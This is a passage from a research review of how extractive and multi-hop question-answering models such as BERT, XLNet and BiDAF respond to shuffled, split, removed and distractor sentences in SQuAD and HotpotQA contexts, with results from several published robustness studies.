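When $n$ sentences are shuffled, the chance that two consecutive sentences stay together in the same order is $1/n$, or 17% for six sentences. The shuffles therefore broke about five out of six links between consecutive SQuAD sentences, yet BERT-large's performance hardly fell. This fits the earlier finding that most SQuAD questions need only one sentence. Performance fell most on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. It fell less on DuoRC than on CoQA, although DuoRC's contexts are twice as long, so the demands of the questions seem to matter at least as much as context length.

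Sugawara and colleagues draw a conclusion only when a model answers a question correctly without the original sentence order. One model's success shows that the question doesn't require that order. A failure is less informative, because another model might have succeeded.

F1 on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions fell from 82.6 to 78.4, while F1 on unanswerable ones rose from 79.9 to 81.9, so the two changes partly cancel in the overall score. The reader evidently abstained more often when the text was out of order. That would also explain why it lost 4.2 points on answerable questions, while a BERT-large trained on SQuAD 1.1, which cannot abstain, lost only 1.2.

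Sen and Saffari's model lost 5.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 when sentences were shuffled, while Sugawara and colleagues' model lost 1.2. It is unclear why the losses differ. Sugawara and colleagues used the larger BERT, which may explain their smaller loss, but neither study tested both sizes on the same shuffled text.

### Broken references

Shuffling can separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to, as in the V&A museum example, and phrases such as "two years later" or "the latter" from the sentences they depend on. Neither study asked people to answer questions about contexts with shuffled sentences, so we don't know how much a careful human's performance would also drop.

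Sugawara and colleagues also replaced every personal and possessive pronoun in the context with a marker for an unknown word, leaving the sentences in order. BERT-large's F1 fell by 0.3 on SQuAD 1.1, by 0.9 on CoQA and by 1.4 on DuoRC. A SQuAD 1.1 context has only about two such pronouns, compared with 49 in a DuoRC context. If the model can do without the pronouns, broken pronoun references probably explain little of the F1 it loses on SQuAD when sentences are reordered.

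However, deleting a pronoun disrupts the context less than shuffling its sentences. The sentence still follows the one about its subject, which gives the reader a clue. Shuffling keeps the pronoun but may make it seem to refer to the wrong thing. The experiment also did not cover words such as "this", which can link two sentences just as closely.

### Answers that change in both directions

A small fall in the average score can hide many changed answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and shuffling the context sentences makes 40 correct answers wrong and 28 wrong answers correct. The score falls by only 1.2 points, but 68 answers have switched between right and wrong. All 68 count against the model's stability, provided the shuffled passages still support the same answers.

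Human edits can produce gains of this kind. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* identified 85 cases in which at least two encoder readers failed on the original Wikipedia paragraph and succeeded on an edited version. Copy editing and elaboration, which aim to improve an article, sometimes caused errors, while vandalism sometimes helped. The averages for shuffled contexts are therefore best read as a lower limit on how often sentence order affects an answer.

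### Sentence order in pretraining

BERT may be so tolerant of shuffling because its pretraining did little to teach it about sentence order. Lee, Hudson and colleagues (2020), in *SLM*, pretrained one BERT-base model on ordinary text and another on text with shuffled sentences, then fine-tuned both on SQuAD. The model pretrained on shuffled text did slightly better, with 90.1 F1 against 89.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 80.5 against 79.4 on SQuAD 2.0. Lee and colleagues concluded that BERT does not use structure above the sentence level. They suggested that shuffling may act as regularisation, making training harder in a way that discourages overfitting.

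The differences are small, but a separate experiment in the same paper shows that learning the relations between sentences can help a question-answering model. Lee and colleagues added a marker to the start of each sentence and trained the model to put shuffled sentences back in order. With all the pretraining text shuffled, this task raised F1 from 90.7 to 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1 and from 80.4 to 83.4 on SQuAD 2.0. Shuffling only half the text added another 0.3 points on each dataset. BERT's ordinary pretraining apparently doesn't require it to learn these relations.

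### People looking for edits that break BERT

In *Human Adversarial QA*, Rahurkar, Olson and Tadepalli (2020) had people search for changes that would make BERT fail, whereas random-shuffle tests report an average over one or a few orders. The 15 participants had taken a graduate course in deep learning or had some research experience in it. They all worked on the same ten SQuAD paragraphs, with four minutes for each.

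For each paragraph, participants saw a question that BERT had answered correctly, along with the correct answer. They edited the paragraph, checked BERT's new prediction, and repeated this as often as time allowed. They could change single words or whole sentences, as long as the correct answer stayed in the paragraph. When BERT gave a wrong answer, they submitted the paragraph and could look for another way to fool it. Rahurkar and colleagues removed duplicates, and a human expert checked that the successful paragraphs kept their meaning and still contained the answer.

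On average, 36.2% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 10% for the hardest paragraph to 64% for the easiest. The ten published rates average 37.5%, so the 36.2% is probably an average over participants.

| Successful edit (BERT, 2020) | Count |
|---|---|
| Splitting the key sentence | 24 |
| Adding a distractor sentence | 19 |
| Reordering sentences | 15 |
| Paraphrasing the key sentence | 15 |
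| Removing sentences | 13 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 10 |
| Lengthening the key sentence with a phrase such as "In reality" | 6 |
| Misspelling a word | 6 |
| Merging the key sentence with another | 4 |
| Making a reference harder to resolve | 4 |
| Inserting garbage or special characters | 2 |

Changes to whole sentences account for 75 of these 118 successes. In one case, the question was "How are chloroplasts similar to mitochondria?" and the answer was that they contain their own DNA. When a participant split the key sentence in two and moved the halves apart, BERT's answer changed from right to wrong. Rahurkar and colleagues report that people still found the question easy, but give no human scores.

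One sentence in the original mentions chloroplasts, mitochondria and DNA. Suppose it is split into a sentence stating that chloroplasts contain their own DNA and another, further down, stating that mitochondria contain their own DNA. Neither sentence describes a similarity. A person sees it by combining them, while a span-extraction model has to give a high score to words in one sentence because of information in the other.

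Besides the split, two other edits made BERT fail on this question. One was a paraphrase, "Chloroplasts contain their own DNA, as do mitochondria", which shows that BERT could fail even when the facts stayed in one sentence. The other misspelled the second organelle as "Mitochondira", which suggests that BERT depended on an exact match with a word in the question.

Reordering is harder to interpret. Rahurkar and colleagues suggest that BERT may take its answer from the sentence that best matches the question. This would explain why some reorderings had no effect, since moving a sentence leaves its words unchanged, but it doesn't explain the 15 successes. Some of those, including the chloroplast example, also involved a split. Others may result from searching, because a six-sentence paragraph has 720 possible orders and a participant needed only one that worked. The successes are consistent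 with the small average losses under random shuffling.

Merging succeeded only four times. In a paragraph about the Ottoman Empire, joining the first two sentences with "because" changed BERT's answer. This edit is questionable, since "because" adds a causal claim that the original sentences may not make. A semicolon would have joined them without adding that claim.

### Reading the counts

Rahurkar and colleagues don't report how often participants tried each kind of edit, so the counts don't establish that BERT was most vulnerable to splitting. If participants tried 40 splits and 5 merges, then 24 and 4 successes would mean success rates of 60% and 80%.

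According to the paper, participants tried paraphrasing more often than any other edit, but it succeeded 15 times, compared with 24 for splitting sentences. Splitting must therefore have had the higher success rate, at least among these participants and paragraphs.

The remaining differences are uncertain. If splits and reorderings were equally likely to appear among the successes, a division at least as uneven as 24 to 15 would occur about one time in five. This calculation overstates the evidence for a difference because it treats the successes as independent. A participant who found a split that worked could reuse it, and all the successes come from ten paragraphs. Participants also combined edits, which Rahurkar and colleagues say worked best, so the model may have failed on a paragraph counted as a split because of another edit.

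The overall success rate also has problems. It presumably counts every prediction a participant requested, in which case someone who tested each small change would have a lower rate than someone who made several changes at once. An attempt succeeded if BERT's prediction did not match the reference answer, so a slightly longer or shorter span might have counted as wrong. The counts also do not separate wrong answers from the cases where BERT returned nothing.

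Rahurkar's study is good evidence that informed people could quickly find meaning-preserving edits that broke a BERT reader. Estimating how often splitting a sentence breaks it would require a fixed procedure that splits the key sentence for every question in a large sample. Yigit and Amasyali (2024) list splitting among rule-based methods in *From text to multimodal*, a survey of attacks on question-answering systems, but Rahurkar's participants edited freely while watching BERT's answers.

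### A split, worked through

In an invented example, the context is "The bridge, designed by Ana Ruiz, opened in 1931. Paul Stern designed the rail bridge, which opened in 1958." The question is "Who designed the bridge that opened in 1931?", which has four content words: "designed", "bridge", "opened" and "1931". The first sentence of the context contains all four, and the second contains three. A model can therefore answer correctly just by choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

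The key sentence can be split in two: "The bridge opened in 1931. Ana Ruiz designed it." The first sentence has three of the content words but names no person, and the second, which contains the answer, has only "designed". The sentence about Paul Stern still has three and also names a person, so the same reader now answers "Paul Stern", while a careful human still answers "Ana Ruiz".

On average, the shared words are as far from the answer after the split as before. In the original, "bridge", "designed", "opened" and "1931" are 3, 2, 1 and 3 words from the answer, or 9 in total. After the split, the distances are 4, 1, 3 and 1, also 9 in total. If the split is instead worded "The bridge opened in 1931. It was designed by Ana Ruiz", the distances are 8, 2, 7 and 5, or 22 in total. Two splits with the same meaning can present quite different problems to a reader.

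Moving the halves apart can also make the edit invalid. If the sentence about Paul Stern comes between them, the "it" in "Ana Ruiz designed it" appears to refer to the rail bridge, so the original answer is no longer clearly correct. To avoid this, the second half would have to name the 1931 bridge.

Splitting a sentence should not trouble human readers if the references stay clear. *From Lengthy to Lucid* (2023), a review of methods for handling long sentences, describes a study in which annotators rated two-sentence and three-sentence versions of complicated sentences. The study found that splitting made the text easier to understand. A program, however, usually has to handle more than a new full stop. *Split and Rephrase* (2017) points out that splitting usually requires a change of syntax, such as turning a relative clause into a main clause.

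### Four explanations of failure

When a reader fails after a split, there are at least four possible causes:

1. **Lost overlap.** The sentence that contains the answer shares fewer words with the question.
2. **Distance.** More words separate the answer from the words it shares with the question.
3. **A new reference.** The reader has to work out what "it" or "this" refers to.
4. **Unfamiliar form.** Training contained few questions whose answers depended on sentences of this shape.

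Most splits change several of these at once. Separating the causes requires pairs of contexts that differ in as little as possible.

| Cause | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost overlap | "The bridge opened in 1931; Ana Ruiz designed it." | "The bridge opened in 1931. Ana Ruiz designed it." |
| Distance | "The bridge opened in 1931. Ana Ruiz designed the bridge. Rain fell all day." | "The bridge opened in 1931. Rain fell all day. Ana Ruiz designed the bridge." |
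| New reference | "The bridge opened in 1931. Ana Ruiz designed the bridge." | "The bridge opened in 1931. Ana Ruiz designed it." |

Both versions of the semicolon pair have the same words at the same distances, so only the sentence boundary changes. BERT has no separate unit for a sentence and processes a full stop like any other token. If it fails more often on version B, it has learned to link the answer to the evidence less reliably when a full stop separates them. Both versions of the distance pair contain the same three sentences, so their total length is the same.

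The pair that tests a new reference has a flaw, because replacing "the bridge" with "it" also removes a word shared with the question. Another version can control for this: "The bridge crosses a river. Ana Ruiz designed it, and it opened in 1931." The model still has to work out what "it" refers to, but the sentence with the answer contains three of the question's four content words. If a model fails on this version, that would suggest the reference is the problem.

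To test whether a model fails on split sentences because their form is unfamiliar, an experimenter would train one model on ordinary contexts and another on split sentences from unrelated articles, then test both on the same text. If only the second model handles the split bridge sentence, experience with the form explains the difference.

Experimenters would have to make all these edits without looking at the reader's predictions, use questions that it originally answered correctly, and have people answer both versions. None of the splitting experiments described here does this.

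### The evidence so far

Two studies offer indirect evidence about these explanations. Jia and Liang found that distractors misled models less often when the paragraph repeated a run of words from the question, and splitting a sentence can break up such a run. Shinoda and colleagues found that models scored lower when the nearest word shared with the question was at least three words from the answer, though those questions may have been harder for other reasons.

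A harsher test by Sugawara and colleagues gives some support to both lost overlap and distance as explanations. They cut contexts into pieces as long as the answer, keeping the answer whole, and shuffled the pieces. If the answer is "Ana Ruiz", the original bridge sentence is cut into "The bridge", "designed by", "Ana Ruiz", "opened in" and "1931".

| BERT-large on SQuAD 1.1, F1 (2019) | Trained on ordinary text | Trained on text shuffled the same way |
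|---|---|---|
| Pieces shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 82.4 |
| Pieces shuffled across the whole context | 35.9 | 68.0 |

BERT-large scored 91.5 on ordinary text. Shuffling words within sentences and shuffling them across the context both destroy the grammar, but only shuffling across the context scatters the question's words into other parts of the paragraph. It lowered the score by 26 points more than shuffling within sentences did, or 14 points more when the model had trained on similar text. The remaining gap is consistent with both lost word overlap and greater distance between words, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The model is not responsible for the whole gap, because shuffling also makes some questions unanswerable. In a sample of 20 questions, annotators judged that 70% were still answerable after shuffling within sentences and 40% after shuffling across the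 context.

The same table shows how much an unfamiliar form can reduce scores. Shuffling within sentences lowered BERT's score by 29 points, and training on shuffled text recovered 20 of them. A split sentence is far less strange than a shuffled one, so its unfamiliarity should reduce scores much less.

The evidence is mixed on whether new references cause errors. In the deletion experiment, BERT-large hardly needed the pronouns in SQuAD contexts. But in Rahurkar and colleagues' study, BERT gave a wrong answer after an edit that created a reference. The original stated that water on the eastern side flowed toward the Atlantic and water to the west flowed toward the Pacific. The edited version first mentioned both sides and then used "the former" and "the latter". The edit also moved "eastern" into a different sentence from "Atlantic", so it changed overlap and distance too.

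Dadu, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Text Simplification for Comprehension-based Question-Answering*, split sentences in SQuAD's contexts using a transformer trained on a million sentence splits from Wikipedia's editing history. They discarded splits that were repetitive, came from very short sentences, or were rated as unnatural by a language model. About 77% of the sentences passed these filters, and they kept the original sentences for the rest. Human raters gave a sample of 50 an average of 4.1 out of 5 for preserving the content.

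Their program often introduced new references when it split sentences. For example, it took the phrase "due to their affair" from a sentence about preferential treatment and made it a separate sentence, "This was due to their affair." A model that failed on such a split might have trouble working out what "This" refers to or connecting facts that are now in different sentences.

RoBERTa-base scored 86.6 F1 after training on the split contexts and 86.3 after training on the originals. Training on one version and then the other raised the score to between 87.6 and 87.8, but those models also trained for twice as many epochs, which may account for the gain. The dataset leaves out questions whose answers the program could no longer find word for word, including answers that a split had broken up.

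The near-equal scores suggest that training on split sentences doesn't harm a model's performance. They don't show how often splitting the key sentence causes a model trained on ordinary text to change a correct answer. That would be easy to measure with Dadu and colleagues' data, which pairs each split paragraph with its original. An experimenter could collect the questions that the ordinary model answers correctly from the original paragraph but not from the split one, and check how many a model trained on split text gets right.

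## Removed sentences and missing supporting evidence

Unlike splitting, merging or reordering sentences, removing a sentence takes facts out of the context, so the correct response depends on which sentence was removed.

| What goes | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Everything except the key sentence | Usually the same answer |
| The key sentence | Abstain |
| One of several supporting sentences | Abstain, or at least lose confidence |

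Cutting a context down to its key sentence is usually a valid alteration, as are removals that leave all the evidence in place, like some of those that Rahurkar and colleagues' participants tried. Removing evidence is not valid, because a careful person would then stop answering. A model that still gives the same answer may be overstable.

### Keeping only the key sentence

The first sentence of the weather paragraph still gives gravity as the cause of falling precipitation after the other sentences are removed. Most SQuAD questions should still be answerable after such a cut, since few need more than one sentence. The exceptions are questions whose key sentence depends on its neighbours. For example, "Ana Ruiz designed it" doesn't answer who designed a bridge unless an earlier sentence mentions the bridge.

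A correct answer when only the key sentence is left is weak evidence of understanding, because the task has become much easier. A 20-word sentence has only 210 possible answer spans, compared with thousands in a typical paragraph. For a "who" question, if the sentence names only one person, the model can answer correctly without using the rest of the question. A wrong answer is more informative, since it suggests that the model had relied on something outside the key sentence.

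Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran a similar experiment on the Children's Book Test, where a model reads 20 sentences and fills a gap in the next one. The model chooses from ten candidate words, so this is not span extraction. They gave either all 20 sentences or only the last to a memory network, which stores the passage in pieces and looks up the relevant ones.

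| Missing word (accuracy, 2018) | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

The memory network did about as well with only the last sentence as with the whole passage, except on common nouns. But it was a weak model. Kaushik and Lipton also tested a stronger one, the Gated Attention Reader, which filled in 74.9% of the missing names correctly when given the full passage. A better model may therefore have needed the other 19 sentences.

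Kaushik and Lipton tested whether a model needs both the question and the passage to do well on SQuAD. QANet scored 79.1 F1 on the ordinary data, 14.8 when they assigned the questions at random, and 4.0 when they replaced the passage with a random arrangement of candidate answers separated by random words. They concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed. QANet clearly needed both inputs, but these scores don't show how many of a passage's sentences it needed.

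### Removing the key sentence

A reader trained only on SQuAD 1.1 cannot abstain when the key sentence is removed, because it always outputs the highest-scoring remaining span.

Its probabilities don't give a reliable warning either. Take the bridge example, with the question "Who designed the bridge that opened in 1931?" Suppose that "Ana Ruiz" scores 9.0, "Paul Stern" 6.0 and "1958" 4.0, and that no other span matters. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. Now delete the sentence about Ana Ruiz. If the other scores stay the same, the probability of "Paul Stern" becomes

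$$\frac{e^{6.0}}{e^{6.0}+e^{4.0}}\approx 0.88$$

The wrong answer's probability has risen from 5% to 88% without any new evidence for it, because the softmax only compares the remaining spans with one another. A no-answer score of 5.0 wouldn't help, since "Paul Stern" still scores higher.

Word overlap seems to make abstaining harder. Sen and Saffari calculated the share of each question's words that also occurred in its context, then counted how many of their five BERT models handled the question correctly. With more overlap, more models answered the answerable questions correctly, but fewer abstained on the unanswerable ones. Deleting a key sentence usually removes some of the shared words, so the loss may be easier to detect than a carefully written unanswerable question. The loss wouldn't be easier to detect in the bridge example, because the sentence about Paul Stern still contains three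 of the question's four content words.

*Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) describes a test using generated texts that discuss the question and mention the correct answer, but give no evidence connecting the two. The researchers' model copied an answer from the text in 73.1% of cases and made one up in 26.5%, so it almost never abstained.

When the model copied, it chose the correct answer more than 28 times as often as any other entity. The paper suggests confirmation bias, in which the model favours an answer it has already learned. Alternatively, the texts may have contained few other names of the right type. In either case, exact match would give full marks to an answer the text doesn't support.

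### HotpotQA

To test the effect of removing one of several supporting sentences, researchers need questions that depend on more than one fact. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) collected 112,779 such questions. Crowdworkers read the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, wrote a question that required both, and marked the supporting sentences.

Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, in which one paragraph identifies something that the other describes. Answering "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" requires first identifying him as Thom Yorke, then finding his date of birth. Comparison questions are about two similar things, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. Some have "yes" or "no" answers, so models built for HotpotQA need to be able to give those answers as well as extract spans.

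In the standard setting, the context contains the two supporting paragraphs and eight distractor paragraphs, in random order. A search program picks distractors that share words with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Yang and colleagues limited the development and test sets to the hardest questions, which a question-answering model of the time could not answer with confidence. They judged that 92.0% of the development questions required several reasoning steps.

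If the paragraph linking Thom Yorke to Radiohead is removed, the context may still contain his date of birth, but nothing connects the date to the question. A model that used that link should assign lower confidence to the date.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a reader that cannot combine information from different paragraphs, because it runs BERT-base on each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a "no answer here" score, which training pushes towards 0 if the paragraph contains the answer and towards 1 if it doesn't. The reader takes its final answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

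This reader reached 67.08 F1 on the development set. The best reader on the leaderboard at the time, which could process the paragraphs together, scored 69.76 F1 on the hidden test set.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can look for a former name there without first reading about the reserve.

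Min and colleagues measured how much such clues help by cutting every question down to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name". The reader still scored 52.13 F1.

People could use the same clues. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, each with eight distractors and the supporting paragraph that contained the answer, but without the other supporting paragraph. The students scored 82.06 F1, while a different group who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37.

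The researchers then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why one paragraph was so often enough.

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs needed | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught; the context mentions several universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer; only one actress in the context held such a post |
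| Redundant conditions in the question | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, whom the question also describes in two other ways; the company had one founder |
| One-step question | 8% | The release date of an album |
| Faulty or ambiguous answer | 4% | |

The 27% and Yang and colleagues' 92.0% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Min and colleagues considered only bridge questions and took the distractor paragraphs into account. A question can require two steps in principle and still have only one plausible answer among ten particular paragraphs.

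The students still answered some of the 27% correctly with a paragraph missing. If they had failed all of those questions and done as well as usual on the rest, they would have scored about 64 (73% of 87.37), not 82. Some students probably guessed correctly between two or three candidates, or already knew the answer.

The reader did much worse on comparison questions. It scored 70.54 F1 on those that needed only one paragraph and 54.46 on those that required both, which is close to chance because many of the latter offer only two possible answers.

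Min and colleagues tried to replace the weak distractors with stronger ones. For each question, they took 50 paragraphs with high word overlap and kept the eight that their reader scored as most likely to contain the answer. The reader's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, and to 40.73 when the new distractors also had to describe the same type of thing as the supporting paragraphs.

After training with distractors chosen this way, the reader recovered to 60.10 and 58.42, respectively. It still couldn't combine paragraphs, so it must have found other clues within single paragraphs. Choosing distractors that force a reader to take both steps is evidently hard.

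### Paragraphs that defeat the shortcut

Limiting a model to one paragraph shows how well it can answer questions without combining facts, but a model given all ten paragraphs might still combine them. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested whether models do this by adding paragraphs that only a model using the first reasoning step could reject. In a sample of 50 bridge questions, they found 26 that a model could answer by matching a few words of the question to one sentence.

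One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. One supporting paragraph names the company as Tata Consultancy Services, and the other says that its headquarters are in Mumbai. No other paragraph mentions a headquarters, so the first step is unnecessary. Jiang and Bansal's procedure, AddDoc, removes the shortcut in three steps:

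1. It copies the supporting paragraph that contains the answer and replaces the answer with a similar word, so "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi".
2. It replaces the paragraph's title wherever it occurs with a random title from the dataset. "Tata Consultancy Services" becomes "Valencia Street Circuit", so the false paragraph no longer concerns Warrier's employer. If the copy also names the other supporting paragraph's title, AddDoc replaces that too.
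3. It puts the new paragraph into the context in place of an original distractor.

The context now mentions two headquarters, in Mumbai and Delhi, and only the paragraph about Warrier shows which one answers the question. For the main test, Jiang and Bansal added four such distractor paragraphs for each supporting paragraph that contained the answer. AddDoc creates them without querying the reader, so every reader is tested on the same contexts.

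They tested a reader similar to BiDAF and a two-step version that attends to a different part of the question at each step and learns to find the linking name first. They trained each with and without the extra task of identifying the supporting sentences.

| Reader, ordinary training (exact match, 2019) | Original paragraphs | With AddDoc |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.32 | 26.67 |
| One-step, also identifies supporting sentences | 43.12 | 34.00 |
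| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 |
| Two-step, also identifies supporting sentences | 46.41 | 32.30 |

AddDoc does not alter comparison questions, which make up 21% of the development set. The one-step reader's overall loss of 16 points therefore comes entirely from the other 79%, on which it lost about 20 points. In 96.3% of its failures, the predicted span included text from an added paragraph.

The drop suggests that the readers often relied on matching words rather than on whose headquarters the paragraph described. However, four near copies of the right paragraph add a lot of distractor text. A reader could make some use of the link to Tata Consultancy Services and still choose Delhi because so many other spans are plausible. The experiment shows that the link had too little influence on the readers, but it doesn't establish that they ignored it.

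Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found none in which the false answer contradicted the correct one. They also found questions that AddDoc cannot make harder, such as one asking who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. A single paragraph names the film and its producers and says that it was Kent's debut as a director.

### Disconnected reasoning

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) developed a test that measures how much of any reader's score could come without combining facts. They call it disconnected reasoning when a reader handles each supporting fact without using the other, then just puts the results together.

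Let $C$ be the context and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two supporting paragraphs. The test runs the reader twice, once on $C$ without $f_1$ and once on $C$ without $f_2$. Of the two answers, it keeps the one to which the reader gives the higher score. Call this answer $\hat a$, and the reader's answer from the full context $a_C$. With $a$ as the reference answer, the question's disconnected score is

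$$\min\big(F_1(a_C,a),\;F_1(\hat a,a)\big)$$

The rest of the reader's F1 on that question counts as combining facts. If the reader scores 1.0 with the full context and 0.4 with the divided one, 0.4 counts as disconnected and 0.6 as combined. The minimum prevents a reader from getting a disconnected score for a question it fails with the full context.

Their example asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. Suppose a reader gives these answers, with invented scores:

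| Context | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both supporting paragraphs | India | 9.0 |
| Without the Cold War paragraph | India | 8.5 |
| Without the India paragraph | Korea | 3.0 |

The higher-scoring answer from the two divided contexts is "India", which is correct. Both F1 values are 1, so the question counts entirely as disconnected reasoning. The reader only needed to find a country that became independent, without comparing any years.

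Suppose the context also contains a paragraph about Ghana's independence in 1957. With the full context, a reader that compares the years still answers "India". Without the Cold War paragraph, nothing favours India over Ghana. If the reader answers "Ghana" with a score of 5.0, which is higher than the 3.0 from the other divided context, the disconnected score is 0 and the reader gets full credit for combining facts. If it picks "India" by chance, the test counts the question as disconnected, even though the reader used the year when it was available.

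Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet-Base and to a recurrent reader from 2018, both trained on ordinary HotpotQA. XLNet scored 71.9 F1, but only 17.5 of those points counted as coming from combining facts. The recurrent reader scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points from combining facts. Almost all of XLNet's lead of nearly 12 points therefore came from answers it could also give from divided contexts.

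The models might have done poorly on contexts with a missing paragraph simply because training included none. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1% and 5% of the divided examples. The results hardly changed, and the published figures average the results at 0%, 1% and 5%. The test also gave the expected result for an XLNet model that processed one paragraph at a time. This model cannot combine facts across paragraphs, and its disconnected score was nearly equal to its full score.

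The test shows that a model can answer without combining the facts, but not that it did so when both were present. A model may guess when a fact is missing and still use both facts when they are available. The 54.4 points that XLNet could get from divided contexts are therefore best treated as an upper estimate of its disconnected reasoning on ordinary contexts.

Trivedi and colleagues then built a harder test, in which a reader must also judge whether the context is sufficient. Each question comes with three contexts of nine paragraphs. One lacks $f_1$, another lacks $f_2$, and the third lacks only a distractor. The reader must label the first two insufficient and the third sufficient, and if it gets any label wrong, it scores 0 on the question. Unlike the ordinary HotpotQA score, this scoring rewards a reader for recognizing that a fact is missing.

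An XLNet model trained directly on the divided contexts shows how much of each test a disconnected reader could pass. It reached 59.8 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA but only 40.7 when it also had to judge whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Adding this requirement also lowered the F1 of the XLNet model that processed one paragraph at a time, from 67.4 to 44.1.

### Removing the sentences a reader cites

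Many HotpotQA models also list the sentences that supposedly support their answer. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, tested whether the answer depended on those sentences. They removed up to four of them, starting with the one the model rated most relevant, and ran the model again. As a control, they removed up to four sentences the model had rated irrelevant.

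The experiment used a 2019 reader by Qi and colleagues, which builds on BiDAF's design. Removing the cited sentences changed 77.06% of its answers, so about 23% stayed the same without them. Removing the other sentences, which should not have mattered, changed 16.39%.

The 77% of answers that changed are weaker evidence of comprehension than they seem, because a span reader has to change its answer if the removed sentence contained the only mention of it. The 23% that didn't change are more informative, but they have several possible causes. The answer's words may occur in another sentence, the answer may be "yes" or "no", or the reader may have used a sentence that it didn't cite. The last of these clearly happened, since 11.55% of the reader's answers came from outside the cited sentences.

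Schuff and colleagues therefore built a version that first selects its supporting sentences and then blanks out the rest before choosing an answer. Only 1.53% of its answers lay outside those sentences, and removing them changed 86.05% of its answers. But its F1 was 59.99, compared with 63.76 for the original model, which had apparently got some answers right by using text it didn't cite as support.

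### What an unchanged answer proves

If a model gives the same answer after a supporting fact is removed, the model may be using a shortcut, the context may also state the fact elsewhere, or the fact may never have been necessary to answer the question. A removal test alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Repeated facts are the easiest to check, because people can judge whether another paragraph could replace a supporting one. Trivedi and colleagues had crowdworkers judge this for 115 HotpotQA questions, each with one randomly chosen distractor, and found only two distractors that could replace a supporting paragraph. With eight distractors per question, the chance that at least one could do so rises to about 13% if they are independent. Repetition therefore explains some surviving answers, but probably not most of them.

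This result seems to conflict with the students' 82 F1 without one supporting paragraph because the two groups had different tasks. Trivedi and colleagues' crowdworkers judged whether the evidence was sufficient, while Min and colleagues' students had to give an answer. The bonobo paragraph alone is insufficient because it doesn't establish which animal the reserve protects, but anyone forced to answer would guess the pygmy chimpanzee.

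For the same reason, a model isn't always at fault when its answer stays the same after supporting sentences are removed. In Min and colleagues' sample, 34% of bridge questions had redundant conditions or needed only one step, so a careful person could also answer them from one paragraph. In another 35%, the distractors were so weak that only one answer was plausible. A model that gives that answer has taken a shortcut, but the test didn't require anything more. The better criticism is that the model remains just as confident without the supporting evidence, when it could have abstained.

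A fairer test would combine removal with addition. An experimenter could add a paragraph about another singer's birth to the Radiohead question's context, then run the model with and without the sentence that links Thom Yorke to the band. If the model gives Yorke's date with the linking sentence and is much less confident without it, it probably used that sentence. If it gives his date with equal confidence both times, it relied on something else. If it gives the other singer's date both times, the shortcut has led to a wrong answer.

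A test that deletes supporting sentences needs a control, because deleting any sentence shortens the context and can change the scores. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, paired each deletion of a supporting sentence with the deletion of another sentence of exactly the same length from the same paragraph. They used questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, and four generative language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In preliminary data, the answer survived both deletions in 63% to 78% of pairs.

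Among the pairs with unchanged answers in their main test, they checked whether the models' outputs showed that the supporting sentence was missing. If the models had lost confidence, the probability of the original answer should have fallen more after this sentence was deleted than after the control deletion. This happened in only 53.9% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Comparing the scores of all possible first words, including very unlikely ones, identified which deletion had removed the supporting sentence in 82.7% of pairs. The missing evidence had affected the models' scores but hardly showed in their confidence in the answer.

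These percentages don't apply to span readers, because a generative model can produce an answer from memory even when the context no longer mentions it. The matched control can be used with span readers, but none of the removal tests on them described here, which date from 2018 to 2020, matches the lengths of the deleted sentences in this way. Lei and Liu also point out that an annotated supporting sentence may not be necessary, so an answer that stays the same when that sentence is removed may still be supported.

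## Training on altered contexts

In ordinary SQuAD, the sentence worded most like the question usually contains the answer, so training rarely penalises a model for choosing it. Adversarial training adds altered examples in which that choice is wrong. A model trained this way may learn to check a sentence's names and dates against the question, or it may only learn to recognise the alteration. Testing it on alterations absent from training can show which it has learned.

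### The first attempt

In 2017, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with added distractor sentences. Paying crowdworkers to edit a distractor for every training question would have cost too much, so they ran only AddSent's automatic steps and appended the unedited sentences to the training paragraphs. They trained one BiDAF model on these examples together with the originals, and another on the originals alone.

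| Test (BiDAF F1, 2017) | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
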